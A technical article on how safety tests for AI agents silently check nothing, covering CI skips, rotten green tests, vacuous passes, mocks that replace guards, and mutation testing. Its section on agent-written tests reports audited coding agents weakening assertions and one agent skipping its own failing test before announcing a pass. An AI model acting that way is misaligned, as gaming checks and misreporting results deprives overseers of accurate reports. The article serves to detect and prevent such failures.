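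| Test | Needs | Pull request | Nightly | Weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path parsing | nothing | ran | ran | ran |
| Sandbox starts | sandbox | ran | skipped | skipped |
| Local model loads | GPU | skipped | ran | skipped |
| Hosted model replies | API key | skipped | skipped | ran |
| Guard blocks outside path | sandbox and GPU | skipped | skipped | skipped |

The payroll test never runs because it needs a sandbox and a GPU, and no server has both. Each server still reports two passes and three skips, and returns 0. A checklist of resources would also look complete, because one server has a sandbox and another has a GPU.

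The gap appears when the team combines the tests that each server executed and compares the result with a list of all the tests. In Python, where `|` merges two sets and `-` subtracts one from another, this takes two lines:

```python
executed = pull_request | nightly | weekly
never_ran = all_tests - executed
```

The first set contains four tests, and the second contains the payroll test.

Searching for tests that appear as skipped in all three logs would miss any test that one server never collects. Suppose the weekly server lacks a package and pytest abandons the whole file. The payroll test then appears as skipped in two logs and is missing from the third. For the same reason, the list of all tests can't come from these logs alone. The team could produce it on a fully equipped machine and store it with the code.

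The names must also match exactly, because running a test on a CPU provides little evidence about its GPU version. A test that runs only once a week can't block the change that breaks the guard, because that change may have merged days before the test runs. Even a test in the executed set may have returned before reaching its assertion.

NVIDIA's developers did a similar search on cuda-python, which lets Python programs use the company's GPUs. They added a step that scans the logs for tests skipped under every configuration. *EPIC: Tests that never run in CI*, an issue in the project's repository, lists more than 100 of them. Twelve check data exchange with PyTorch, one for each number format. The developer who opened the issue suspects that some tests never run because PyTorch is too heavy to install everywhere, and suggests installing it in a few configurations. Judging by their names,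 others seem to need several GPUs.

The developer notes that the company's quality assurance team often runs these tests on other platforms, so they are not necessarily unused. But a contributor can't tell that from a green build, and the developer worries that unused tests will decay just as unused code does. The developer therefore proposes in the issue that each test carry a comment saying that continuous integration doesn't cover it.

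### When is a skip justified?

Without skips, a suite for portable software would fail on almost every machine. A contributor with a laptop would see hundreds of failures caused by missing GPUs, and could easily miss a real fault among them. People who expect the build to fail also stop investigating failures.

Skips also let developers write tests before the thing they test exists. *Unit testing, model validation, and biological simulation* (Sarma, Jacobs and colleagues, 2015) describes this practice in OpenWorm, a project to simulate a roundworm. Its developers often add tests of biological data before the data are in the database, and skip those tests until the data arrive. If every unfinished feature failed the build, the server would reject all the early contributions. Expected failures also draw attention to what is missing, and the share of tests that pass becomes a measure of progress.

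For unfinished code, a strict expected failure is safer than a skip. Once somebody writes the code, the test passes unexpectedly and the build fails until someone removes the marker. A skipped test gives no such signal, as the note in Thrift's test file shows. But an expected failure makes little sense for a missing GPU, because the test is supposed to pass on any machine that has one.

### Making absences visible

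For a missing resource, the same test can skip on a laptop and fail on the server that is supposed to have it:

```python
def require_sandbox():
    if sandbox_available():
        return
    if os.environ.get("MUST_HAVE_SANDBOX") == "1":
        pytest.fail("this server should have a sandbox")
    pytest.skip("no sandbox on this machine")
```

The team sets the variable only on the servers it has equipped with a sandbox. If an update later breaks the sandbox, the build fails instead of skipping the safety tests. This doesn't help in the example with three servers, where no machine was supposed to have both resources. PyTorch applies the same idea to entire jobs. It names three core jobs that maintainers are not allowed to mark as unstable, including one that runs on an ordinary processor and one that runs on a GPU. If any of the three reports no result, PyTorch says the viable/strict branch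 should not advance.

A reviewed list of allowed skips covers more cases. Each entry names a test, the configuration that may skip it and the reason, and the build fails if the tool skips anything else. Adding a skip then requires a change to the list, which a reviewer can question. The build should also flag entries for tests that have started to run again, and the NVIDIA issue suggests that its log analysis could do this for the proposed comments. However, reviewers may approve entries too readily, and the list can't catch a test that was never collected, because that test produces no skip.

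Requiring a minimum number of executed tests is easy and catches missing files. But it treats all tests as equal, so a team can lose a safety test, gain two trivial ones and still meet the minimum. A percentage has the same fault, since a rule that 98% of the tests must run would have allowed Red Hat's entire proposed exclusion. Separate minimums for each component, or a named list of safety tests that must run, would avoid this.

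These checks need a status for work that didn't happen. Evron recommends that scanners record errors, timeouts and unreadable replies from the model as "not analyzed", and that their developers test whether every shipped rule runs in at least one default configuration. A test suite can do the equivalent in a final job that gathers the results from every server, computes `never_ran` and fails if any safety test is in it. On GitHub, that job needs the `always()` condition, because otherwise GitHub could skip it when an earlier job fails, and the merge might go ahead without it.

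## How can a test run and still check nothing?

A test can run to the end without checking the result. *PyNose* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) collected 33 test smells, or weaknesses in test design, from earlier research. Many concern only tidiness, such as an unexplained number in an assertion. Rotten green tests, which pass without executing all their assertions, are a more serious problem.

*Rotten Green Tests* (Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues, 2018) argues that a rotten test, whose assertion never runs, is worse than no test. If a function had no test, a coverage report, which shows the parts of a program that ran during testing, might reveal the gap. A rotten test runs the function, so the report counts it as covered even though nothing checked what it did. A reviewer who skims the file also sees a reasonable assertion. By contrast, a smoke test contains no assertions by design because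 its author only wants to know whether the code runs without crashing.

### Four ways to miss an assertion

*RTj* (Martinez, Etien and colleagues, 2019) uses four categories of rotten green test. The Python examples below illustrate each category with the guard on the delete tool.

In a context-dependent test, the assertion is inside a branch that the test doesn't take:

```python
def test_block_is_logged():
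    result = guard.check("../payroll.csv")
    if result.blocked:
        assert "payroll.csv" in guard.log
```

If the guard lets the path through, the test skips the assertion and passes, so a failure of the safeguard also disables the check. Martinez and colleagues found a similar test in Apache Flink, a system for processing data streams. It checks the data type that Flink infers for a function, but only if Flink infers one, which never happened in their run.

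A skip test returns before it reaches its assertion:

```python
def test_guard_follows_links():
    if not sandbox_available():
        return
    make_link("notes.txt", target="../payroll.csv")
    assert guard.check("notes.txt").blocked
```

If a test uses `return` to exit early on a machine without a sandbox, pytest counts it as a pass. If the test called `pytest.skip` instead, the summary would at least count a skip. The condition for exiting early can also be wrong. Delplanque's team found ten tests of the compiler for Pharo, a programming language, that were meant to run only when a method's source code was available. The condition was reversed, so the tests returned early whenever the source code was available.

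An assertion inside a loop never executes if the list is empty:

```python
def test_guard_blocks_known_attacks():
    for path in load_paths("attacks.txt"):
        assert guard.check(path).blocked
```

This test passes if the file is empty, or if it has moved and `load_paths` returns an empty list instead of an error. Martinez and colleagues call such tests "fully rotten". The name is confusing because the category covers any unexecuted assertion that the other categories don't, even if other assertions in the test run. In *Rotten Green Unit Tests*, Robinson (2021) gives an example from LLVM, a large collection of compiler tools. A loop asserted that every group in a list had exactly one member, but the list never contained any groups. The corrected test asserts that the list is empty.

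The fourth category, the missed fail, involves an assertion that is certain to fail, which programmers put on a line that the test should never reach:

```python
def test_guard_raises_error():
    try:
        guard.open("../payroll.csv")
        assert False, "the guard let the path through"
    except Exception:
        pass
```

The guard should raise an error when the test tries to open the file. If it doesn't, the next line is supposed to fail the test. But a failed assertion in Python is itself an exception, so `except Exception` catches it and the test passes whatever the guard does. Calling `pytest.fail` would avoid this, because it raises an exception that `except Exception` doesn't catch. Using `pytest.raises(PermissionError)` is simpler still, and it passes only if the guard raises that error.

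In the Java example from Martinez and colleagues, a developer wrote `assertTrue(false)` instead of using the framework's `fail()`. Both fail the test in the same way, so the mistake is mostly stylistic. Aranega and colleagues discuss the missed fail and the missed skip as smells caused by misusing a testing framework.

### Finding assertions that never ran

A search of the source code can list a test's assertions, but it can't tell which of them will run. A record of the run shows which assertions executed. If none did, however, the record doesn't reveal whether the test was supposed to have any. Detectors therefore combine the two. DrTest, the tool that Delplanque's team built for Pharo, works in four steps:

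1. It lists the testing framework's basic assertion functions.
2. It searches the test code for helpers, which are functions that call an assertion or another helper, and repeats the search until it finds no more.
3. It replaces each assertion function and helper with a version that records the call and then does its normal work, and runs every test.
4. For each test that passed, it compares the assertions in the source code with the record of the run.

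In simplified form, the comparison has four possible results:

| The source contains an assertion | An assertion ran | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Good test |
| Yes | No | Rotten green test |
| No | No | Smoke test |
| No | Yes | Good test that reached its assertion indirectly |

The first version of DrTest recorded only whether any assertion had run during a test, so a developer could hide a rotten loop from it by adding a trivial assertion at the top, such as a check that the test data were not empty. RTj, the Java tool, counts how often each line runs during each test, so it can identify which assertion did not run.

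Robinson modified a copy of Google Test, a framework for testing C++ programs, to detect assertions that never execute. Each assertion sets a flag when it executes, and at the end the program lists every assertion whose flag is still unset. *Rotten Green Tests project* (2021), a discussion on LLVM's mailing list, explains that the results of the individual tests don't change, but the program returns a failing exit status. A continuous integration server would therefore mark the build as failed.

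Another developer asked in that discussion why an ordinary coverage tool couldn't find the same lines. Robinson replied that it could, but that it was "quite clear" that nobody had used one that way. For a Python project, the easiest way to start is probably to include the test files in the coverage measurement and look for assertions that never ran. However, if several tests share a helper, a combined coverage report shows its assertion as covered once any of them reaches it, even if the others never do.

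### How common are rotten green tests?

Delplanque's team first ran DrTest on eight parts of Pharo, then published a larger study in the 2019 conference paper *Rotten Green Tests*. Martinez and colleagues ran RTj on popular Java projects from GitHub. Robinson's *Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* (2023) gives results for LLVM.

| Study | Code examined | What the tool reported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
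| Delplanque and colleagues, first analysis | 14,539 tests in 8 parts of Pharo | 34 tests | 0.2% of tests |
| *Rotten Green Tests*, conference paper | 19,905 tests in Pharo projects | 294 tests | 1.5% of tests |
| Martinez and colleagues | 67 Java projects | 427 tests in 26 projects | 39% of projects |
| *Rotten Green Tests in Google Test* | LLVM's unit tests | 183 assertions | no total given |

These rates are hard to compare because the studies count different things. The conference paper analysed each place where a test calls an assertion, which probably explains part of the rise from 0.2% to 1.5%. Of the 427 Java tests, 253 were context-dependent, 110 fully rotten, 48 skip tests and 16 missed fails. They were also unevenly distributed, with 111 in one planning program, OptaPlanner, and 369 in ten projects.

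Some of these reports are false alarms. About a third of the 34 tests in the first Pharo analysis were marked as expected failures or left assertions out on purpose, for example because a shared test applied only to certain kinds of collection. One Java test, in the StreamEx library, has separate assertions for Java 9 and for other versions, so every run leaves one branch unused. RTj labels such cases as a special type of context-dependent test, so some of the 253 may be harmless. Robinson's detector can raise similar false alarms when a test's parameters determine which assertions apply. It also misses rotten assertions in helpers.

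One Pharo test was supposed to write a collection to a stream and then check each item in the resulting text. Its author misunderstood how streams work and read from a variable that stayed empty, so the loop containing the assertion never ran. Somebody reported the problem in February 2013, but the test was passing and the report was closed without action. The test was still there at the end of 2017.

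A rotten test can also hide a bug in the program. Five of the Pharo compiler tests covered a feature that rewrites a method's compiled code while the method is running. The feature had a bug that inserted an early return into the tests just before their assertions, so the tests passed instead of catching it. Aranega and colleagues later examined about 100 mature projects in each of Java, Pharo and Python. They found rotten tests in all three languages, and in Pharo and Python they found bugs that such tests had hidden.

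In their 2019 conference paper, Aranega and colleagues report that DrTest has no false negatives. They define a false negative as an assertion that the tool labels as executed when it was not, so an assertion that executes but could never have failed doesn't count as one.

### Preconditions that change with the code

A test can be sound when written and become rotten later. A test of Zinc, Pharo's networking library, fetches a web page and returns early if the server redirects the request. When Delplanque's team ran it, the server redirected the request, so the test checked nothing. Machine learning code contains many assumptions that can later become false, because teams often replace models, rename settings and change the scale of a score. The four examples below are again illustrations.

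In the first, the assertion depends on a model's name:

```python
def test_filter_flags_attack():
    model = load_filter()
    if model.name == "filter-v1":
        assert model.classify(ATTACK) == "unsafe"
```

Once the team upgrades to `filter-v2`, the test checks nothing. Adding an `else` branch that calls `pytest.fail("no check for this model")` would make the test fail until somebody updates it. A test also skips its assertion if the condition is `if config.get("strict_mode")` and a developer renames the setting, because Python's `get` then returns `None`. Writing `config["strict_mode"]` would raise an error instead.

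The second example loops over a model's replies and checks those that a classifier flags as harmful:

```python
def test_flagged_replies_are_withheld():
    for reply in run_prompts(HARMFUL_PROMPTS):
        if harm_score(reply) > 0.9:
            assert reply.withheld
```

If the classifier breaks and gives every reply a score of zero, the assertion never runs. A rotten-test detector would find that, but it would miss a classifier that flags one reply in a hundred when it should flag fifty, because the assertion would have run once. To catch both faults, the test could include replies known to be harmful and require the classifier to flag all of them.

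In the third example, the assertion always executes:

```python
def test_model_refuses():
    replies = [r for r in run_prompts(HARMFUL_PROMPTS) if not r.error]
    assert all(is_refusal(r) for r in replies)
```

If the API key has expired and every request returns an error, the list of replies is empty, and Python's `all` returns `True` for an empty list. The test passes vacuously, but it is not rotten, and every detector described above would class it as good.

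The fourth example calculates how often the model complied with a harmful request:

```python
def test_compliance_rate():
    replies = [r for r in run_prompts(HARMFUL_PROMPTS) if not r.error]
    rate = np.mean([complied(r) for r in replies])
    if rate > 0.05:
        pytest.fail("the model complied too often")
```

With no replies, NumPy, Python's standard library for numerical work, gives the mean as NaN ("not a number") and issues a warning. Checking whether NaN is greater than any number returns false, so the test passes. The line `assert rate <= 0.05`, which is equivalent for ordinary numbers, would fail because that comparison with NaN is also false. A detector that looks for unexecuted assertions can't distinguish this case from a real pass, because the call to `pytest.fail` also goes unexecuted when the model refuses everything, which is the result the team wants.

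A test that checks whether a new version of a model gives the same outputs as the old one can also miss NaNs. NumPy's `assert_allclose` treats two NaNs as equal by default, so the test passes if both versions return only NaNs.

In the third and fourth examples, one extra line before the check would expose the missing replies:

```python
assert len(replies) == len(HARMFUL_PROMPTS)
```

It makes the precondition a check that can fail, but it doesn't prove that the replies are real answers, since a service might return an empty string for each prompt.

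Tests of machine learning code often use loose assertions because exact outputs vary. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Beyond Accuracy* that tests in deep learning projects may check only the shape or range of an output. They describe a classifier that reported perfect accuracy and a loss (a measure of prediction error) of zero, without any error message. The developer had chosen a loss function that always returns zero when a model has a single output. A test asserting only that the loss is a non-negative number would have passed, but one asserting that the loss is never exactly zero would have caught the mistake. Of the 9,129 projects the study examined, 68% contained no unit tests.

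### What smell detectors can see

PyNose checks the source code of Python tests against 18 rules without running anything. Five of the rules bear on empty passes:

- An "empty test" contains no executable statements.
- An "unknown test" contains no assertion.
- A "redundant assertion" is always true or always false, for example because it compares a value with itself.
- "Conditional test logic" means that the test contains an `if`, `for` or `while` statement.
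- "Exception handling" means that it contains `try` and `except`, or raises an exception itself.

The last two rules match all four earlier guard examples once they are rewritten for unittest. PyNose recognises only unittest classes, so it ignores pytest functions like the ones shown here. The rules also match tests that work properly, because a loop over 50 attack paths looks the same in the source code as a loop over none. They would probably miss the `all` example, since it has no control statement and its assertion isn't always true.

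Wang, Li and colleagues compared PyNose with their own labels for 37 test files. PyNose found 96% of the smells present, and 94% of its reports were correct. A report counted as correct if the test matched the description of a smell, even if the test was not empty. Even by that measure, 20% of the reports of conditional test logic were wrong, because PyNose also flagged loops that only assigned a variable.

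PyNose found at least one test smell in 98% of the 248 projects it was run on and in 84% of their test classes. A developer who gets a warning about almost every file has little reason to suspect the file whose list is empty. The rules for missing and redundant assertions are much more specific, and a team could reasonably make builds fail on those rules only.

A newer Python tool, falsegreen, looks mainly for tests that can't fail or that check the wrong thing. Its categories include assertions that a test skips, assertions whose failure the test catches and ignores, as in the `except Exception` example, and checks written so that they are always true. Some other categories depend on what happens during a run, such as the order of the tests or the passage of time. Wang, Li and colleagues left out of PyNose any smell that can be detected only by running a test or by knowing which part of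 the program the test is about.

### Tests written by coding agents

Coding agents now write many tests themselves, and the evidence on what those tests check is mixed. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) classified 8,796 assertions that agents wrote while solving programming tasks. Depending on the model, 15% to 20% were sanity checks, such as checking that a value exists or has the right type. Another 17% to 23% checked some property of a value without specifying the exact result.

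The study also counted statements that print a value. These help an agent see what the code is doing, but a test that only prints values will pass whatever those values are. According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a review of research on agents in software development, many agent-written tests work more as a way to observe the code than as tests with real assertions. That is harmless while the agent is debugging, but if the file stays in the project, it adds passing tests that check only for crashes.

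*Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that agents wrote weak assertions more often than human developers did, but not by a large margin. It classed 14.6% of agents' assertions as weak, meaning that they check only whether something exists, is true or has a certain type. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the study's software could not recognise the form of 11.6% of the agents' assertions, against 1.5% of those by humans. The definition is also a poor guide to safety tests. It would class `assert outside.exists()` in the payroll test as weak, although the purpose of that test is to check whether the file exists.

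Automatic filters may not remove empty tests. *Beyond Code Generation* describes TestGen-LLM, a tool from Meta that keeps a generated test if it builds, passes reliably and increases coverage. A rotten green test can meet all three conditions. Asking an agent to keep repairing its tests may not help either. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), a study of generated assertions and mocks, found that more rounds of repair got many more tests to run, but how faithfully the tests captured the program's behaviour did not improve as much. It catalogued 660 faults, all in tests that passed.

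An agent can also make a working test check nothing. For Scale AI, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 successful attempts at benchmark tasks in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. Their test manipulation category covers agents that weaken assertions or add "semantically empty tests". An attempt counts only if the change helped the agent pass, so the category excludes cases where an agent made a test check nothing without affecting its score.

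The audit confirmed a violation of some kind in 196 tasks, counting a task once for each group of attempts by the same model. Copying a solution from the project's history was far more prominent than tampering with tests. In SWE Atlas TW, a benchmark that asks agents to write tests, the share of tasks with any confirmed violation ranged from 0% to 10%, depending on the model. It was 2% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra, the newest models in the audit. These shares include every kind of violation, so the shares for test manipulation alone can't be higher. Each share is based on 50 tasks or fewer.

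In two other cases in the audit, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got an empty pass without editing a test. In one, `TestCleanup` failed, and the agent recognised that its own change was the cause. It then reran the tests in a short mode that skipped `TestCleanup`, left out the package containing it, and announced that the tests had passed.

In the other, the agent was changing Ansible, a tool for managing servers. A test failed on the changed code but passed when Python loaded an older copy of Ansible installed on the same machine. The agent concluded, "Since the tests pass when using the installed ansible, we're good." That run's assertions did execute, but on code the agent hadn't changed. A harness can rule this out by printing where Python loaded the program from and failing if that isn't the folder under test.

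To monitor changes to the tests themselves, a team can record how many assertions each test executes and ask for a review whenever the number falls. This would catch an agent that deletes a check or wraps it in a condition that is never true, but not one that replaces `assert result == "blocked"` with `assert result is not None`, because the count stays the same.

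## What does a mock remove from a safety test?

If a mock replaces a safeguard during a test, the test can run all its assertions without testing the safeguard. Developers have good reasons to use mocks, and a mock can even make a safety test stronger, depending on which part of the program it replaces.

### Stubs, mocks and fakes

Writers on testing distinguish several kinds of stand-in. A stub returns answers the tester fixed in advance. A mock, in the strict sense, also checks how the program uses it, for instance whether the program called it exactly twice. A fake, such as an in-memory database, does the real job in a simpler way. Hora and Robbes (2026) observe in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* that developers tend to call all of these mocks.

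Developers usually mock a component because the real one is slow or hard to set up. Spadini, Aniche and colleagues (2018), in *Mock objects for testing java systems*, interviewed a developer whose tests with a real database took 40 minutes. According to Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, each call to a hosted language model also costs money, and the model's output varies, so a tester may need many attempts to get an agent to use a particular tool. A scripted model replies instantly and makes the same tool call every time.

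Kohl and colleagues, who work at BMW and Amazon Web Services, tested an assistant for drivers using a script that handles the greeting and the vehicle diagnosis. A real model takes over when the customer asks for winter tyres, and the test checks that the agent books the right appointment.

### Replacing the model or replacing the guard

The payroll test improves if a scripted model takes the place of the live one:

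```python
def test_guard_blocks_outside_path(tmp_path):
    workspace, payroll = make_files(tmp_path)
    model = ScriptedModel([delete("../payroll.csv")])

    run_agent(workspace, PROMPT, model=model)

    assert payroll.exists()
```

The script contains only one tool call, the request to delete the payroll file, so the model can no longer decline or misread the prompt. The guard and the delete tool are both real, so if the guard lets the request through, the tool deletes the file and the test fails.

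Now suppose a developer changes the line that runs the agent:

```python
    with patch("agent.guard.check", return_value=BLOCKED):
        run_agent(workspace, PROMPT, model=model)
```

Python's `patch` replaces the guard's `check` function with a mock that always returns "blocked", so the test can pass even if the guard is broken. The test still checks that the agent software obeys the result, since it would fail if the software deleted the file anyway. But anyone who reads the test's name in the results will think that the guard works.

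If the test asserts only that `guard.check("../payroll.csv")` returns "blocked" while the patch is active, it checks nothing, because it compares the scripted answer with itself.

| What the mock replaces | What a pass can establish |
|---|---|
| The model | The guard blocks this particular request |
| The guard | The agent software obeys a block |
| The delete tool | No deletion request reached the tool |
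| The model, the guard and the tool | The agent software passes messages between them correctly |

### Rare requests on demand

The best argument for mocks in safety tests is that they can create a precondition a live model seldom produces. If a live model outputs a request to delete an outside file in 1% of trials, a tester needs about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A scripted model outputs the request every time. Doc2Harness, by Ge and colleagues, uses a scripted stand-in in the same way.

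Mocks can also catch faults that an ordinary assertion misses. In an example from *Executable but Unfaithful*, a payment program should call the bank again only after a timeout. The mock bank times out on the first call and approves the second, but a faulty version of the program then calls a third time. This version returns the same result as the correct one, so the test can expose the fault only by checking that the program called the bank exactly twice.

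A scripted model makes only the requests its author thought of. A live model might try to delete a file through a shell command or a symbolic link, and the scripted test provides no evidence about either route. It also can't show how often a live model would make the scripted requests.

### Four more ways to lose the safeguard

Developers seldom mock the very thing they are testing. In a survey by Spadini and colleagues, respondents said they almost never did so. A safeguard is more likely to disappear by accident, because it sits next to something slow. Take a filter that uses a hosted classifier:

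```python
def is_harmful(text):
    score = call_classifier(clean(text))
    return score > 0.9
```

`call_classifier` is the only step in `is_harmful` that is slow and costs money. A developer who patches all of `is_harmful` avoids the cost, but also removes the cleaning step and the threshold from the test. If someone later mistypes the threshold as 9 instead of 0.9, and scores never exceed 1, the filter will never flag anything and no test will fail. Patching only `call_classifier`, to return 0.95, would save just as much money and catch the mistake. The risk grows when a team puts the `is_harmful` patch in a shared setup file so that no test calls the paid service by accident, because the patch then applies to the filter's own tests too.

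A mock may also accept calls that the real component would reject. Python's plain `Mock` object accepts any method name with any arguments and returns another mock, which Python treats as true. If a plain mock replaces the guard, `guard.check(path).blocked` counts as true even if nobody configured a result. The misspelled `guard.chekc(path).blocked` also counts as true, although it would crash with the real guard.

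A mock can become wrong without anyone editing it, a problem known as mock drift. Suppose a hosted filter marks harmful text with a field called `flagged`, and its provider moves that field inside another one. Code that reads the reply with `response.get("flagged")` now receives `None` and treats every text as harmless. The safeguard no longer works, but the tests still pass because the mock returns the old format.

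People who write mocks tend to leave out failures. *MockMaster* (Asif, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers have to implement each behaviour by hand, so they concentrate on common, successful replies. If every mock guard answers promptly, the tests don't show whether the agent blocks the request (fails closed) or allows it (fails open) when the real guard times out.

Either may be a deliberate choice. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), a proposed design for supervising AI systems, blocks high-risk actions if the safety check takes too long. It may allow lower-risk ones, but only if it logs and escalates them. After repeated timeouts, the whole system switches to a restricted mode. Each of these rules needs its own test, and here a mock of the guard is the right tool:

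```python
    with patch("agent.guard.check", side_effect=TimeoutError):
        run_agent(workspace, PROMPT, model=model)
    assert payroll.exists()
```

The mock raises a timeout error instead of answering. If the agent software treats the error as permission, it deletes the file and the test fails.

### How often do developers mock, and what?

Spadini and colleagues studied four Java systems: Spring, SonarQube, VRaptor and a commercial e-learning site. All four were chosen because they routinely use mocks, so the figures don't describe software in general. About 25% of the 4,419 test files contained at least one mock. Developers mocked only 7% of the dependencies (the classes that a test uses), but their choices were far from random. Of 105 developers surveyed, about 82% said they always or almost always mock web services, and 71% said the same of databases. A hosted model or content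 filter is a web service, so a developer with these habits will probably mock it.

Of 938 classes that developers had mocked at least once, 650 also appeared unmocked in another test. The tests used the other 288 directly only as mocks, although the real versions may have run indirectly. If one of those classes were a safeguard, this would be a serious gap in its testing.

Developers rarely reconsider a mock. In the four systems that Spadini and colleagues studied, 83% of mocks were in the first version of the test file, and developers later removed about 13%. *Executable but Unfaithful* cites the 83% as the share of mocks that developers added because the real component was hard to run, but that figure shows only when developers added them.

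The study also shows that mocks depend closely on the code they imitate. The researchers read 336 changes to mocks and attributed 51% of them to changes in the program itself. In 113 cases the real class's interface had changed, for example through a new method name or an extra parameter. In another 59, only its internal workings had changed.

These are the mocks that somebody updated. A mock that drifted from the real code unnoticed would not appear in the data, so the study doesn't show how many were out of date. Java's compiler also catches some drift by rejecting calls to methods that no longer exist. Python, the language of most machine learning code, doesn't check for this before the code runs. One survey respondent complained, "You are always guessing that what you mock will work".

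### Do coding agents mock more than people?

Hora and Robbes examined 1.25 million commits (saved code changes) from 2025, in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects that had files for configuring coding agents. Among commits that changed test files, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of those without a recorded agent. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives these as shares of all commits.

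Some projects need more mocks than others, so a comparison within each project is more informative. In the 179 projects where agents were most active, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for others, which the study rates as a small effect. In 282 projects with less agent activity, it was 27% for agents and 24% for others, a negligible effect. The study counts uncredited agent use as human work, which may hide part of the difference.

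Agents probably mock somewhat more, at least where teams use them heavily, but the study doesn't show that agents mock too much. It found mocks by searching for names containing words such as "mock" or "fake", and it did not examine whether each one replaced something the test should have exercised.

*Executable but Unfaithful* removed the mocks from 165 sets of tests, hid the code of the real dependencies, and had models and agents write new mocks. It kept an agent's answer only if the tests passed, but only 54% of the stubs that agents wrote for Python projects returned the same value as the reference version, compared with 66% when the same model worked without an agent. A different value can still be realistic, but a passing test is weak evidence that a mock resembles the real component.

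Written instructions may help. The maintainers of browser-use, a tool that lets agents operate a web browser, told Claude Code to "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects". Their only exception is the language model, which is usually the right thing to mock in a safety test. Hora and Robbes found five commits in which agents added mocks to that project, two of which seemed unrelated to the model. Of about 112,000 such instruction files on GitHub, 102,000 mentioned tests but only 13,000 mentioned mocks.

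### Keeping mocks close to the real component

The easiest remedy is to build the mock from the real interface. In Python, adding `autospec=True` to `patch` makes the mock reject arguments that the real function wouldn't accept. This takes seconds and catches many wrong calls, but it doesn't check whether the mock's scripted answer is realistic.

MockMaster, a system from Asif and colleagues, also generates the mock's replies. It reads a service's specification and uses a language model to produce varied replies, including timeouts and server errors. In one example, a program that rents out beach equipment refuses rentals during storms or high winds, and a final safety check stops the program if the forecast contains anything but sun or cloud. A handwritten mock would probably return either a sunny day or a storm. MockMaster produced a sunny, calm day with dangerous surf, which passed the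 storm and wind rules and triggered the final check.

On ten services, Asif and colleagues found more distinct failures with MockMaster than with handwritten mocks or live services. The average cost was below $0.20 per service, and the time ranged from 2 to 54 minutes. However, MockMaster relies on the specification being correct, so if the real service departs from it, the generated mocks will be wrong.

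A contract test compares the mock with the real component by running both through the same checks:

```python
@pytest.mark.parametrize("make_guard", [RealGuard, FakeGuard])
def test_guard_contract(make_guard):
    guard = make_guard()
    assert guard.check("../payroll.csv").blocked
    assert not guard.check("notes.txt").blocked
```

A contract test runs the same assertions against the mock and the real guard, so if somebody changes the real guard and its answers change, the real guard's half of the test fails. Asserting that a harmless input is allowed rules out a guard that blocks everything. Contract tests cover only the listed cases, and testing a hosted service requires a key and costs money. If the server has no key and skips the real guard's half, the contract test becomes a silent skip.

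A team can also record real replies and play them back. *Mimicking Production Behavior with Generated Mocks* (2022) does this for software already in use, turning observed behaviour into mocks. Recordings are realistic at first, but they go out of date. An expiry date, after which the test fails until someone makes a new recording, limits how old a recording can get. Builds will then sometimes fail when nobody has changed the code, so it is better to check the dates in a nightly job than on every proposed change. Recordings also contain only what happened, so if the live model never asked to delete an outside file, playing back its replies won't test the guard.

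None of these methods shows that the parts work together. Kohl and colleagues warn that a test of how components interact provides little insight if every component is a mock. They run fast tests of single components first, then tests of interactions, then tests of the whole system, and stop at the first layer that fails. Their evidence that this saves time is qualitative and comes from their own projects.

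A reasonable minimum is one end-to-end test per safeguard, with the real guard, the real tool and a real file that the tool could delete. A script can still stand in for the model, as long as someone updates it when a new model formats its tool calls differently. These tests need a sandbox and could be silently skipped without one, so they belong on the list of tests that must run.

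## Would the tests notice if the safeguard were removed?

The most direct way to find out whether a test depends on a safeguard is to remove the safeguard and run the test again. If the test still passes, it provides no evidence about the safeguard. Mutation testing applies this idea to many deliberate faults, introducing them into the program one at a time. Vacuity checks in model checking change the requirement instead. Many teams rely on code coverage, which takes less computation but only measures which code the tests run.

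### What coverage leaves out

Code coverage is the share of a program that runs during its tests. Line coverage counts the lines that run, while branch coverage counts the outcomes reached at each decision. An `if` statement therefore has full branch coverage only when its condition has been both true and false. Neither measure shows whether an assertion checked the result.

*Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) describes a small Java class that stores a number, initially zero. Its `add` method adds to the number, and another method reports whether the number is even. The test adds 6 and asserts that the result is even. Every line and branch runs, so coverage is 100%. But if a developer deletes the contents of `add`, the number stays at zero, which is also even, and the test still passes.

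The gap between code coverage and fault detection can be very large. In *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote tests for short Java functions. For one function, the tests covered every line and branch but detected only 4% of the planted faults. The model's tests also tended to miss faults at the edge of a range. In a function that validates dates, changing `day < 1` to `day <= 1` makes the first of the month invalid. The model usually tested day 0 and days well inside the month, which give the same results in both versions.

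Low coverage is still a useful warning, because tests can't check a line that never runs.

### How mutation testing works

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward introduced mutation testing in their 1978 paper *Hints on Test Data Selection*. A mutant is a copy of the program with one deliberate fault. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the tests on the original program and confirm that they pass.
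2. Make a mutant, for example by deleting a statement or replacing `<` with `<=`.
3. Run the same tests on the mutant.
4. Record the mutant as killed if at least one test fails, and as surviving if they all pass.
5. Repeat with other mutants and compute the score.

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant differs from the original code in its text but behaves identically, so no test can kill it. Counting equivalent mutants makes a suite look worse than it is, but no algorithm can identify all of them, so published scores are often slightly too low.

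*Test vs Mutant* (2026) names the two assumptions behind the method. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct code, so real faults are usually small. The coupling effect is the assumption that tests that catch simple faults also catch most of the complicated ones.

### Five mutants of the delete guard

Suppose the guard on the delete tool also limits the agent to 20 deletions per run:

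```python
def check(path, workspace, deleted):
    target = (workspace / path).resolve()
    if not target.is_relative_to(workspace):
        return BLOCKED
    if deleted >= 20:
        return BLOCKED
    return ALLOWED
```

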